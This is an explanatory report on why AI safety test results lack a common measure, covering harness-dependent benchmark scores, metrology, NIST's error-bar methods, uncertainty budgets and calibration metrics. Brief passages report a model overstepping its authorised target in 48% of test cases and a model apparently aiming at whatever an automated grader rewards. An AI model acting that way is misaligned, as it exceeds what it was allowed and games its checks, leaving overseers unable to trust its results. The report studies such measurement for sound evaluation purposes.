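# Why AI safety has no common measure, and what international recognition of AI test results would require

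## What a shared measure is, and what AI safety claims rest on now

AI safety evaluation means testing AI systems to find out what they can do, how they behave and how much harm they might cause. Developers test their models before release and publish some of the results. Government institutes and independent groups also run their own tests. Most results are numbers, which people use to rank models, decide on safeguards and show that a company has kept its commitments. So far, AI testing meets few of the conditions that metrology, the science of measurement, sets for comparing such numbers.

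### One model, two scores

In November 2026 OpenAI released a model called GPT-6.2 Astra. ARC Prize, a foundation that builds reasoning tests, has a benchmark called ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small turn-based games without instructions, in which the player has to work out by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reported two scores for the model: 100% and 70.3%. Both are correct. They come from different test setups, a test setup being the software, tools, prompts, time and computing budget through which a model takes a test. (Developers often call the software part a harness.)

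The two setups differ mainly in memory. In the standard setup, every model gets the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes it writes. The "provider adapter" setup uses features that a developer built for its own models, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense a long conversation as it grows. ARC Prize tested the earlier GPT-6 Astra in both setups in September, at six levels of reasoning effort, and published the scores and costs in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Each run cost about $17,000 to $50,000.

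| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Provider adapter | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |

The press mostly compared 99.9% with 62.7%, as in The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Those two scores differ in effort setting as well as harness, since the first was measured at "high" effort and the second at "max". Within the standard setup, the effort setting alone changed the score by 45 points, and more effort did not always raise it, since the model did better with no reasoning than with a little.

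OpenAI and ARC Prize had already argued over which test setup is right. The older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the standard setup, which discarded its reasoning after each action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the score tripled in July when the company switched on one setting that keeps the reasoning and another that condenses old context. OpenAI argued that every benchmark measures a model together with the software around it. ARC Prize replied that a single approach without provider-specific settings keeps the comparison fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Each side has a point, since ARC Prize wants to know how models compare under identical conditions, while OpenAI wants to know how well a model does with the tools its maker intended for it. ARC Prize has since committed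 to reporting both scores with labels.

A score reported without its test setup can mislead readers. The summary table in ARC Prize's *Results* gives one ARC-AGI-3 figure per model: 100.00% for GPT-6.2, 97.72% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 97.46% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and 7.78% for GPT-5.6. The Gemini figure matches that model's adapter score and the GPT-5.6 figure matches its standard score, so the column appears to mix the two. GPT-6.2 leads Claude Fable 5.2 in the table, but Claude leads by 81.2% to 70.3% in the standard setup. Readers cannot convert one kind of score into the other, because the adapter added about 30 points for GPT-6.2 and about 48 for Gemini 4 Argon.

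### What a measurement standard consists of

Reliable thermometers show water boiling at 100 °C at sea level and at about 90 °C on a 3,000-metre mountain, because boiling point depends on air pressure. The pressure is therefore part of the definition of what is being measured, which metrologists call the measurand. "The boiling point of water" is an incomplete measurand because it omits the pressure, and "the ARC-AGI-3 score of GPT-6.2" is incomplete because it omits the test setup. Physicists can correct for altitude because they know how boiling point varies with pressure, but nobody has an equivalent correction for test setups.

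Weighing a steel part illustrates the other elements. The unit is the kilogram, which has been defined by a fixed value of the Planck constant since 2019 and was previously the mass of one metal cylinder near Paris. A written procedure tells the technician how to load the balance and correct for the buoyancy of the air. The result, say 2.0003 kg give or take 0.0002 kg, includes a measurement uncertainty. This is the range of values that the technician could reasonably attribute to the part, given everything known about the weighing. The result also has traceability, an unbroken and documented chain of comparisons back to the agreed reference. The technician checked the balance against a set of weights, a calibration laboratory compared those weights with its own, and a national institute compared the laboratory's weights with its realisation of the kilogram, each stating an uncertainty. A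 buyer abroad whose national institute works from the same kilogram can use the figure without weighing the part again.

An ARC-AGI-3 score has a procedure and, once somebody names the setup and the effort level, something close to a measurand. But ARC Prize published its September scores without a range, and no chain of comparisons ties them to anything outside the test. An AI model is also less stable than a steel part, because a developer can retrain or adjust it after the test. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, counts this among the main obstacles to measuring AI. Perrier finds traceability fairly straightforward only for hardware, where engineers can tie energy use or voltage to international units.

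### Four kinds of scale

A number can also mislead because of the kind of scale it uses. The psychologist Stanley Smith Stevens developed the usual classification of scales, which Perrier applies to AI.

| Scale | What it permits | Everyday example | Perrier's AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Same or different | Blood group | Type of model architecture |
| Ordinal | More or less, without "by how much" | Finishing places in a race | Rank on a leaderboard |
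| Interval | Comparing differences, but no "twice as much" | Temperature in °C | A capability score inferred statistically from many test items |
| Ratio | Differences and ratios | Mass in kg, temperature in kelvin | Training time, energy use, number of parameters |

A statement about measurements is meaningful only if it stays true under every change of numbering that the type of scale allows. The ratio of 20 to 10 degrees Celsius is 2, but the same temperatures in kelvin are 293 and 283, a ratio of 1.04. The ratio of 2 comes from the arbitrary zero of the Celsius scale. Averages have no meaning on an ordinal scale, because any numbers that keep the same order are equally valid. If assessors grade incidents as 1 for minor, 3 for serious and 5 for catastrophic, a system with incidents graded 1, 1 and 5 averages 2.3, and a system with three incidents graded 3 averages 3 and looks worse. If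 the assessors use 10 instead of 5 for catastrophic, the order of the grades is unchanged, but the averages become 4 and 3 and the first system looks worse.

Action counts in ARC-AGI-3 have a true zero, so ARC Prize can properly report that GPT-6 Astra, at maximum effort with the adapter, used 51.7% fewer actions per level on average than the human baseline. The percentage scores of 100% and 70.3% are definite quantities as summaries of performance on these games, but they can at most rank systems on what ARC Prize calls agentic intelligence. Because GPT-6.2 and Claude Fable 5.2 switch places when the setup changes, even that ranking holds only for a named setup.

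Perrier formally defines measuring capability as finding a function *f* from AI systems to numbers such that system *a* is at least as capable as system *b* exactly when *f(a)* ≥ *f(b)*. For such a function to exist, the relation must be complete, meaning that any two systems can be compared, and transitive, meaning that if *a* is at least as capable as *b* and *b* as *c*, then *a* is at least as capable as *c*. Real models fail the first condition whenever one is better than another at some tasks and worse at others. Perrier accepts that a single scale of capability may therefore not exist, and that partial or multi-dimensional orderings may have to replace it. Any common measure for AI would then be a family of well-defined quantities.

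### Three things that "uncertainty" can mean

Writers on AI safety use the word "uncertainty" for three different kinds of doubt.

One kind of uncertainty is doubt about a test result, which is measurement uncertainty in the ordinary sense. With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra scored 98.4% at medium effort and 99.9% at high effort. Without repeated runs, nobody can tell whether the 1.5-point difference came from the effort setting or from chance.

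A model may also express doubt about its own answers. A doctor asks whether two drugs interact, and the model answers yes and puts its confidence at 90%. If such answers turn out right about nine times in ten, the model is well calibrated. (Calibrating an instrument, in the sense of checking a balance against known weights, is a separate matter that happens to share the word.)

Another uncertainty concerns future harm, such as the chance that criminals will use a given model in a major cyberattack next year. Analysts cannot observe that event in a test, so they have to infer its likelihood from capability tests, assumptions about what attackers want and the state of defences.

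Progress on one of these does little for the others. A laboratory could measure a model's calibration to within half a point and find it poor, and a perfectly calibrated model could still be very useful to an attacker.

### Metric, benchmark, threshold, standard, law

People in policy debates confuse five further terms, and drink-driving rules help to distinguish most of them. The concentration of alcohol in the blood is a metric, a rule for turning observations into a number. In most US states the threshold, the value at which consequences follow, is 0.08 grams per 100 millilitres. A technical standard is a document that experts agree on through a recognised body. In this case it specifies how accurate a breath analyser must be and how to check it. The law makes driving above the threshold an offence and may require police to use analysers that meet the standard. Standards are usually voluntary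 until a law or a contract refers to them.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, like an exam paper with its marking scheme, and has no close counterpart in roadside drink-driving tests. ARC-AGI-3 is one example. AI developers often use benchmark results to define their capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which they promise stronger safeguards. The drink-driving threshold came with a metric and a standard for the measuring instruments, but developers have set AI thresholds while the way to measure them is still unsettled.

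### Who finds the common measure missing

*The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue et al., 2025) states that metrology has only recently entered AI risk assessment and that current approaches generally lack standardisation, repeatability and precision. The paper sets out research priorities from a conference in Singapore in April 2025, which more than 100 people from 11 countries attended. Contributors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, of Chinese universities, and of the British, Japanese and Korean AI safety institutes, all in a personal capacity.

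Their main worry is validity, the degree to which a test supports the conclusions people draw from it. They find that existing benchmarks and audits are often weak in three respects, which ARC-AGI-3 can illustrate. Internal validity fails when a score reflects an artefact of the test, as OpenAI alleged of a setup that discarded its model's reasoning. External validity concerns whether results apply outside the test. ARC Prize itself cautions that its games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals and do not represent the open-endedness of the real world. Construct validity concerns whether the test captures the abstract property it is supposed to measure. For ARC-AGI-3 that property is agentic intelligence; for safety tests it may be deception or a tendency to seek power, which are harder to define. The document synthesises expert opinion and reports no measurements of its own, but it carries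 weight because people from competing companies and countries put their names to it.

Song and colleagues ask for better tests, but Perrier argues that there is a more basic problem: the field has never settled what quantities it measures or which scales they sit on. Perrier describes AI evaluation as a collection of "largely incommensurable practices and incomparable results", and proposes that anyone making a measurement claim be required to declare four things: the set of systems it covers, the set of numbers it uses, the rule that links the two, and the transformations that leave the claim's meaning intact. The proposal is a single author's outline, with no worked AI measurement to show that it succeeds. It is already useful as a checklist, however, because very few published safety claims would pass it.

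### What a safety claim looks like today

OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 as the world's most intelligent and aligned model, "aligned" meaning roughly that a model behaves as its developers and users intend. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* supports this claim partly with a test the company built itself, drawing on an earlier incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards OpenAI applies in its products, did so in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 0%.

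A drop from 48% to zero is good evidence that the newer model oversteps less often on these tasks. The strength of that evidence depends on the number of attempts, since zero failures in 30 tries is compatible with a true rate near 10%. The drop is not enough to support the claim "most aligned in the world", which would require a definition of alignment and results for rival models on the same test. A LessWrong essay, *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, asks how OpenAI defines "aligned" and why it places its model above Claude Fable 5.1.

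The same difficulty arose with GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The research firm SemiAnalysis gave it an alignment score of 37.6% on a benchmark called GDPx, against a previous best of 9.3%, and traced much of the gain to healthcare and insurance tasks in which the model asked permission before acting and did not leak personal data. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, quoted that result and still judged the model "pretty misaligned", partly because it seemed to aim at whatever an automated grader would reward. The two findings need not conflict, because "alignment" is being used for both care with personal data and fidelity to what a user wants, which are different properties. The score is four times the previous best, but that does not make the model four times as aligned.

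This kind of vagueness wastes money and time. Song and colleagues point to large safety margins as one consequence. A developer or regulator who cannot tell how close a model is to a dangerous capability has to impose safeguards early or accept a risk of unknown size. Repeated testing is also expensive. ARC Prize's twelve September runs of GPT-6 Astra cost about $358,000 in total, for one model on one benchmark, and every other body that needs its own figures under its own conditions would have to pay again. Mutual recognition, an arrangement under which parties accept each other's results without repeating the work, is meant to avoid that expense, but it requires everyone to know what a result refers to.

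A regulator in another country who receives OpenAI's 0% figure can trust it, disregard it or try to reproduce it. Reproducing it would require the tasks, the test setup and a rule for what counts as going out of scope. OpenAI would have a reason to withhold the tasks, because a developer that has seen a test can train a model to pass it. Song and colleagues recommend keeping test materials secure for this reason.

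## Error bars on a test score: the US standards institute's 2026 method

A regulator who reruns a developer's test will rarely get the same score, because language models choose their words partly at random and can answer a question correctly one time and wrongly the next. To judge whether a difference between two scores is meaningful, the regulator needs to know how large a difference chance alone could produce. Statisticians usually estimate this with the standard error, the typical distance between an estimate and the true value, and the 95% confidence interval, which extends about two standard errors to either side of the estimate. Both are routine in other sciences, but Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that most question-and-answer tests of AI models still lacked them.

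In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a statistical method for AI benchmarks as report AI 800-3. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) separates two quantities that evaluators usually report as one number. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the particular questions in a benchmark. Generalized accuracy is its performance on the wider population of similar questions that the benchmark samples. The best estimate of both may be the same, for example 80%, but the uncertainty around it differs.

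### Why the two accuracies need different standard errors

Suppose a model scores 80% on a test of 198 science questions. It always gets 72% of the questions right, always gets 12% wrong, and gets each of the remaining 16% right half the time. If somebody repeats the test with the same questions, only the results on that 16% can change. If somebody writes 198 new questions of the same kind, the shares that the model always gets right or always gets wrong will change too, so the score can move further.

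The variance, meaning the average squared distance from the mean, splits along the same line. Let *x* be the model's chance of answering a given question correctly. The between-question variance *B* measures how much *x* differs from one question to another. In this example it is 0.72 × (1 − 0.8)² + 0.16 × (0.5 − 0.8)² + 0.12 × (0 − 0.8)² = 0.12. The within-question variance *W* is the average of *x*(1 − *x*), which is zero for a question that the model always gets right or always gets wrong, and 0.25 for a coin toss. Here it is 0.16 × 0.25 = 0.04. For *n* questions with *K* trials each, the standard error is the square root of:

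- generalized accuracy: *B*/*n* + *W*/(*nK*)
- benchmark accuracy: *W*/(*nK*)

Miller derived the formula for generalized accuracy by treating the questions as random draws from an unseen "super-population". For benchmark accuracy, the questions are fixed, so their selection adds no uncertainty and *B* drops out of the formula.

| Trials per question | Generalized: standard error | Generalized: 95% interval | Benchmark: standard error | Benchmark: 95% interval |
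|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 points | 74.4–85.6% | 1.4 points | 77.2–82.8% |
| 10 | 2.5 points | 75.1–84.9% | 0.45 points | 79.1–80.9% |
| 100 | 2.5 points | 75.2–84.8% | 0.14 points | 79.7–80.3% |

Repeating the same questions can make the benchmark figure as precise as evaluators want, but it barely improves the precision of the generalized figure. Ten trials on each of 198 questions produce 1,980 answers and a generalized standard error of 2.5 points. One trial on each of 1,980 different questions costs about the same and lowers that error to 0.9 points. Evaluators still need at least two trials on some questions, because a single answer cannot show whether the model would get the same result again.

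The common shortcut is to divide the standard deviation of all the question scores by √*n*. According to NIST's *New Report*, this gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy. With one trial per question in the example above, the benchmark accuracy intervals would be twice as wide as necessary.

The right standard error depends on the claim. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of a driving theory test whose questions are public, where only performance on those questions matters. Similarly, a regulator may want to know only whether a model will reveal how to make any of the substances on a fixed list of banned chemicals. A laboratory that reruns another laboratory's questions to check its work also needs the benchmark standard error, and would miss real discrepancies if it used the larger generalized one.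 But most safety claims are about a general ability or tendency, and those need the generalized standard error.

Both formulas assume that the questions are independent, and often they are not. Some reading tests ask several questions about each passage, so a model that misunderstands the passage gets them all wrong. Miller found that allowing for this on one such test, DROP, raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. The formulas also fail when a score is at or near 0% or 100%. OpenAI reported 0% for GPT-6 Astra on its overstepping test, and the formulas would give that score a standard error of zero, however few attempts OpenAI had made, because every result was the same. Safety tests often produce such scores, and evaluators then need a method for rare events.

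### How a mixed model works

The averages above use nothing but the scores. With a generalized linear mixed model (GLMM), an analyst also estimates how able each AI model is and how hard each question is. Other fields have used GLMMs for a long time, but few AI evaluators do. A simple version works like this:

1. Treat every answer as the toss of a weighted coin, which comes up "correct" with a probability *p* that depends on the AI model and the question.
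2. Convert *p* into log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Probabilities stop at 0 and 1, which makes them awkward to add and subtract, but log-odds have no limits. A probability of 50% becomes 0 and a probability of 80% becomes 1.39.
3. Set the log-odds equal to the AI model's ability minus the question's difficulty. A model with ability 1.39 has an 80% chance on a question of average difficulty (zero), a 35% chance on one that is 2 units harder and a 97% chance on one that is 2 units easier.
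4. Estimate a separate ability for each AI model, but treat the difficulties as random draws from a bell curve and estimate how wide the curve is. Statisticians call the abilities fixed effects and the difficulties random effects, and a "mixed" model has both.
5. Average *p* over the whole bell curve to get generalized accuracy. If the difficulties have a standard deviation of 2, the model in step 3 comes out at about 70%, because hard questions cost it more than easy ones gain it.

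This extra work usually produces a narrower interval, but it requires more assumptions. In the simple version, the evaluator assumes that question difficulties follow a bell curve, that the questions are a fair sample of the population of interest, that a question that is hard for one AI model is equally hard for another of the same ability, and that answers are otherwise independent. A benchmark that mixes trivia with near-impossible proofs would violate the bell-curve assumption. NIST acknowledges that GLMMs need more assumptions than plain averages, but notes that they also provide some ways to check those assumptions.

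A GLMM may add little when a simple paired comparison already gives a clear answer. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, a 2026 comparison of human and AI reviews of scientific papers, used a GLMM to double-check a simpler analysis and reports the same direction of result on all three of its measures. The method is more useful when differences are small or when an evaluator wants to learn about the questions themselves.

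### Twenty-two models on three benchmarks

Keller and colleagues tried the approach on simulated data and on 22 leading language models. They used the benchmarks GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in several languages). On GPQA-Diamond, all the methods gave similar estimates of each model's accuracy, but their intervals differed in width. For generalized accuracy, the plain average had the widest intervals, averaging over repeated trials gave narrower ones, and the GLMM's were narrower still.

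Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The invented example can show how that happens. Suppose a second model scores 77% on the same 198 questions, with ten trials each and similar variances. The standard error of the difference is √2 times that of a single score, or about 0.6 points for benchmark accuracy, so a gap of 3 points is far beyond chance. For generalized accuracy it is 3.5 points, and the gap could easily vanish on a fresh set of questions. The first model is better at this test, and nobody can yet say that it is better at science. (With these formulas the opposite case cannot arise, because generalized accuracy only ever adds variance.)

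That calculation ignores the fact that both models answered the same questions. If the same questions tend to be hard for both, much of the between-question variance cancels out when an analyst subtracts one model's score from the other's on each question. With a correlation of 0.9 between the two models' chances of success, the standard error for generalized accuracy falls from 3.5 to about 1.3 points, and the gap becomes significant again. Wang calculated that on HumanEval, a programming benchmark with 164 problems, two models have to be about 11 points apart before an unpaired comparison of single runs can distinguish them, but only 2 to 4 points apart if the analyst pairs the results and averages repeated answers. Outside analysts can't pair results when developers publish only total scores.

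The GLMMs also gave NIST information about the benchmarks. In GPQA-Diamond, chemistry questions were harder for the 22 models than physics or biology questions. The question writers' difficulty labels bore little relation to how hard the questions were for the models, so either different questions are hard for people and models or the labels are unreliable. The models averaged roughly 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, but their results varied in different ways. On word problems about small tables, results varied more from question to question but were fairly consistent on each one. On judging whether arguments are logically valid, the models were more likely to change their answer to the same question. To measure performance more precisely, an evaluator would want more questions for the table task and could gain more from repeated trials on the logic task.

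None of these benchmarks is a safety test, and all three have many short questions. Tests of dangerous capabilities may have only a few dozen long tasks, or fewer. With 20 tasks instead of 198, the generalized standard error in the example would be about 8 points even after ten trials of each task, and an assumption about the shape of the difficulty curve would be based on only 20 data points. NIST's method is still the right starting point, but for such tests it will mainly show how little they can establish.

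### The state of official guidance on reporting

AI 800-3 is about analysis. NIST has put its practical advice in a companion document, AI 800-2, whose three parts cover choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. The first public draft came out on 30 January 2026, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until the end of March. It appears to be a draft still. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), published in July, builds on the January text and links to it, and NIST's list of updates in early December showed no sign of a final version. (The Network consists of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union.)

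The NIST centre behind both documents has changed its name from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its newest draft covers uplift, which is how much an AI system adds to what people can do without it. NIST opened the draft for comment on 24 November with *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). All of this guidance is voluntary.

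The Network asks evaluators to report standard errors, confidence intervals or their Bayesian equivalent, credible intervals. Some governments already do. When the British and American institutes jointly tested the model Kimi K3, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) included a chart with 95% confidence intervals. The caption gives the confidence level but doesn't specify whether the bars are for benchmark or generalized accuracy, a distinction evaluators are asked to make in AI 800-3.

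### What the intervals leave out

Even a correctly labelled interval covers only the uncertainty from the choice of questions and the randomness of the answers. It leaves out several other sources of error that affect the score. Validity, meaning whether the questions measure the right thing, is a separate issue.

Grading is probably the most important of these for safety tests, because many of them have no answer key and rely on another language model to judge whether a response was harmful. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three language models rate 141 responses from the AILuminate safety benchmark under different prompts and settings. The models agreed that most responses were safe but disagreed about the borderline ones. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, and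 disagreements between judges over particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. Across this test and one on political ideology, ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than they should have been. A longer test makes the problem worse, because the confidence interval shrinks around a score that still depends on the judge.

Messing found that on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark that needs no judge, the questions were the largest source of variation in scores. Accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings of the prompt. NIST also chose benchmarks with answer keys, so its intervals probably look more complete than those the same method would produce on a safety test.

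Elicitation is the work of prompting, equipping and tuning a model so that a test shows what it can do. An evaluator who tries twenty prompts and reports the best score has partly selected for luck. The Network therefore recommends, as a rule of thumb, using 70–80% of the questions for tuning and keeping 20–30% for the final result. This advice is sound, but having fewer questions in the final test increases the standard error. A quarter of 198 questions is about 50, and with ten trials each, the generalized standard error doubles to 5 points.

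The test setup also affects scores, as the two ARC-AGI-3 scores showed, and an evaluator may not see all of it. Cloud providers can run the same model with a shorter memory or in a compressed form that lowers its performance. Accuracy can also vary between runs even when a model's "temperature" is set to zero, which is supposed to remove the randomness in its choice of words. Messing cites an experiment in which the standard deviation between such runs was as high as nine points.

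Contamination means that a model was trained on the test questions, which can raise its score without improving its ability. Developers also update their models, so a score may describe a version that no longer exists. In all these cases, running the same test a hundred more times would reduce the reported standard error but not the actual error.

### An uncertainty budget for an AI test

The *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement* sets out how metrologists combine different kinds of error. The laboratory lists everything that could make its result wrong, estimates the size of each effect as a standard deviation, and combines the estimates. The list is called an uncertainty budget.

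*An Introduction to Measurement Uncertainty* (2026) explains the Guide's two ways of evaluating each individual uncertainty. A Type A evaluation uses statistics from repeated measurements, such as weighing a part ten times. A Type B evaluation uses other information, such as a calibration certificate, a manufacturer's specification or expert judgement. For example, if a gauge displays lengths to the nearest 0.01 mm, the true value can be anywhere within 0.005 mm of the reading. If all values in that range are equally likely, the standard uncertainty is 0.005/√3, or about 0.003 mm.

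The combined uncertainty of independent components is the square root of the sum of their squares. Laboratories usually multiply this by a coverage factor of 2 to get an expanded uncertainty, which gives a range around the result that should contain the true value about 95% of the time.

A budget for the 80% score might look like this, with invented figures throughout:

| Component | Basis for the estimate | Type | Standard uncertainty |
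|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of questions and random variation in answers | Ten trials of each question | A | 2.5 points |
| Grader | Several graders mark the same answers | A | 1.5 points |
| Prompt wording | Repeat runs with reworded prompts | A | 1.0 point |
| Cloud provider | Past checks suggest at most 1 point either way | B | 0.6 points |
| Contamination | Leaked questions may have added 0 to 6 points | B | 1.7 points |
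| **Combined** | Square root of the sum of squares | | **3.6 points** |
| **Expanded** | Combined uncertainty × 2 | | **about 7 points** |

The Guide also says laboratories should correct for known biases. Contamination can only have raised this score, so the laboratory subtracts 3 points, the middle of the range. The result becomes 77% give or take 7, compared with 80% give or take 5 from the statistics alone. The components of the uncertainty add as squares, so the largest ones dominate. The table shows that more questions would reduce the uncertainty, but better prompts would hardly help. Messing used the same reasoning to plan the AILuminate test. Using three prompts and three judges instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. A much larger design, costing 120 times as much, cut it by only another 5%.

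A real laboratory could largely fill in the grader's part of such a table. A panel of judges shows how much they disagree, but three judges can share the same mistake, so somebody also has to compare their verdicts with human ones. The evaluator can measure contamination if it has a comparable set of questions that developers have never seen. Without such a set, the "0 to 6 points" in the table is a guess. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST started a testing programme with hidden datasets in July 2026.

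The Network suggests checking the provider by comparing early results with the developer's published scores and investigating large discrepancies. This may catch a faulty installation, but it uses the developer's claim as the reference, which is a problem when the evaluator's job is to check that claim.

The test setup belongs in the definition of the measurand rather than in the uncertainty budget. GPT-6 Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores at maximum effort were about 36 points apart. If every value between them is treated as equally likely, a single score for the model "in any reasonable setup" would have a standard uncertainty of about 10 points and an expanded uncertainty of about 21, which would make it nearly useless. The definition should also include the model's version and the test date, since no error bar can make an old score apply to a new model.

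An evaluator can estimate the effect of prompt wording by sampling many wordings, and could in principle sample setups the same way. Messing treats different harnesses as variants of the prompt for this purpose. But sampling setups requires a population of them that can be treated as interchangeable. Treating five paraphrases of an instruction this way is reasonable, but it is much less so for a bare interface and one that preserves the model's reasoning between requests.

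Elicitation is the component hardest to put a defensible number on. Tuning on separate questions guards against choosing a method that scored well by luck, but it cannot reveal a better method that nobody tried. The remaining error therefore mostly underestimates the model, by an amount with no known limit. The Guide permits expert judgement, but an expert on balances can draw on long experience with similar balances, whereas few experts looking at GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 would have allowed for two settings that tripled it. An evaluator can report how much effort went into elicitation and whether the score was still rising when the work stopped. The result of a test for a dangerous ability is best stated as a lower bound, with an interval that applies only to the methods the evaluator tried.

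## How sure a model is of its own answers: calibration and reliability

NIST's method deals with an evaluator's uncertainty about a test score. A model can also give a probability that its own answer is correct. That probability looks like a good candidate for a common scale, because a calibrated model is right on nine in ten of the answers it gives with 90% confidence, whether the questions are about chemistry in English or law in Korean.

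To check a model's calibration, an evaluator needs only a confidence figure for each answer and a judgement of whether the answer was right. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, argue that most current benchmarks already provide both. Yet they found no calibration results in any of the public reports they read on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

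### Three ways to obtain a confidence figure

Language models generate text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assign a probability to every possible next token. An analyst who can see these probabilities can measure a model's confidence in an answer by taking the geometric mean of the probabilities of its tokens. For two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the confidence is √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6. A simpler way is to ask the model how sure it is. The analyst can also ask the same question ten times, and if seven of the responses agree, the confidence in that answer is 70%.

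The three figures can disagree because they measure different things. Token probability applies to a particular wording, so a model that splits its probability between "Britain" and "the UK" can give each a low figure even if nearly all its probability is on the same country. Agreement measures how stable an answer is, but a model can make the same mistake every time. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) put 100 trivia questions to two models and then drew three more answers to each. All three extra answers agreed with the original answer in four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight. Stated confidence is generated text, so it depends on training and on how the request is worded. Rewording the request without changing its meaning moved the stated confidence in the same answers by 4 to 8 points on average.

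None of the three signals is consistently best. In Meyer and colleagues' test, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones much better than agreement did. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) used 50 difficult science questions and found agreement slightly better on one measure and stated confidence better on another, but the differences were small enough to be chance. Its third signal was the probability that the model gave to the word "True" when judging its answer, rather than the probability of the answer's own tokens.

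Even a single confidence signal can change with the prompt used to measure it. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept five open models' answers to four sets of questions fixed and changed only the text placed before each answer when measuring its token probabilities. Average token confidence was 15% after the bare question and 73% after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, this change reversed whether token confidence or stated confidence was better calibrated. The definition of the measurand therefore has to specify both the signal and the prompt.

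A low confidence figure can also have two causes. Irreducible (aleatoric) uncertainty comes from the question itself. For example, "What is the capital of Georgia?" has one answer for the country and another for the US state. Knowledge-based (epistemic) uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and more training or a search could reduce it. The usual calibration measures don't distinguish between the two, so a user can't tell from a well-calibrated 50% whether to rephrase the question or look up the answer.

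### Calibration error and the Brier score

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the most common measure. The analyst sorts the answers into groups by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each group, and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (*n*ᵢ/*N*) × |*a*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ|

Here *n*ᵢ is the number of answers in group *i*, *a*ᵢ the share that are right, *c*ᵢ their average confidence and *N* the total number of answers. The Brier score needs no groups. It is the average squared distance between each confidence *p*ⱼ and the outcome *y*ⱼ, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

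Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*p*ⱼ − *y*ⱼ)²

Lower is better for both. A third measure, AUROC, measures discrimination, or how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Confidence assigned at random would score 0.5 on average, and perfect separation would score 1.

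Suppose three models each answer 100 questions and get 75 right:

| Confidence stated | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on every answer | 15 points | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| 75% on every answer | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.5 |
| 95% on 60 answers (57 right), 45% on 40 (18 right) | 0 | 0.1275 | 0.82 |

The first model's Brier score is 0.75 × 0.1² + 0.25 × 0.9² = 0.21. The second model is perfectly calibrated, but users can't tell from its stated confidence which 25 answers to check. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also points out this weakness of ECE. A developer who knows roughly how a model will score on a test could train it to state that figure every time. The third model is much more useful, because 22 of its 25 mistakes are among the 40 answers with low confidence.

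ECE also depends on how answers are grouped by confidence. Suppose a model gives 50 answers at 82% confidence, of which 46 are right, and 50 at 88%, of which 39 are right. With one group from 80% to 90%, average confidence and accuracy are both 85%, so the ECE is zero. Splitting the group at 85% gives a gap of 10 points in each half, so the ECE is 10 points. Small groups also add random error. If a perfectly calibrated model gives ten answers at 90% confidence, their accuracy will differ from 90% by about 7 points on average.

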